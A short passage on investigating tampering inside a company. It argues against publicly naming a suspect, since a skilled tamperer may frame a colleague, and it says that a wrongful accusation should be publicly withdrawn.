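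The account doesn't need to name anyone. A public accusation is hard to withdraw, and a skilled tamperer may have left evidence that points to a colleague. If the company dismisses the wrong person, the real tamperer keeps their access and learns that they can shift the blame. Other employees may stop reporting odd results for fear of being suspected. If the company discovers such a mistake, it should clear the person as publicly as it accused them and reopen the investigation.
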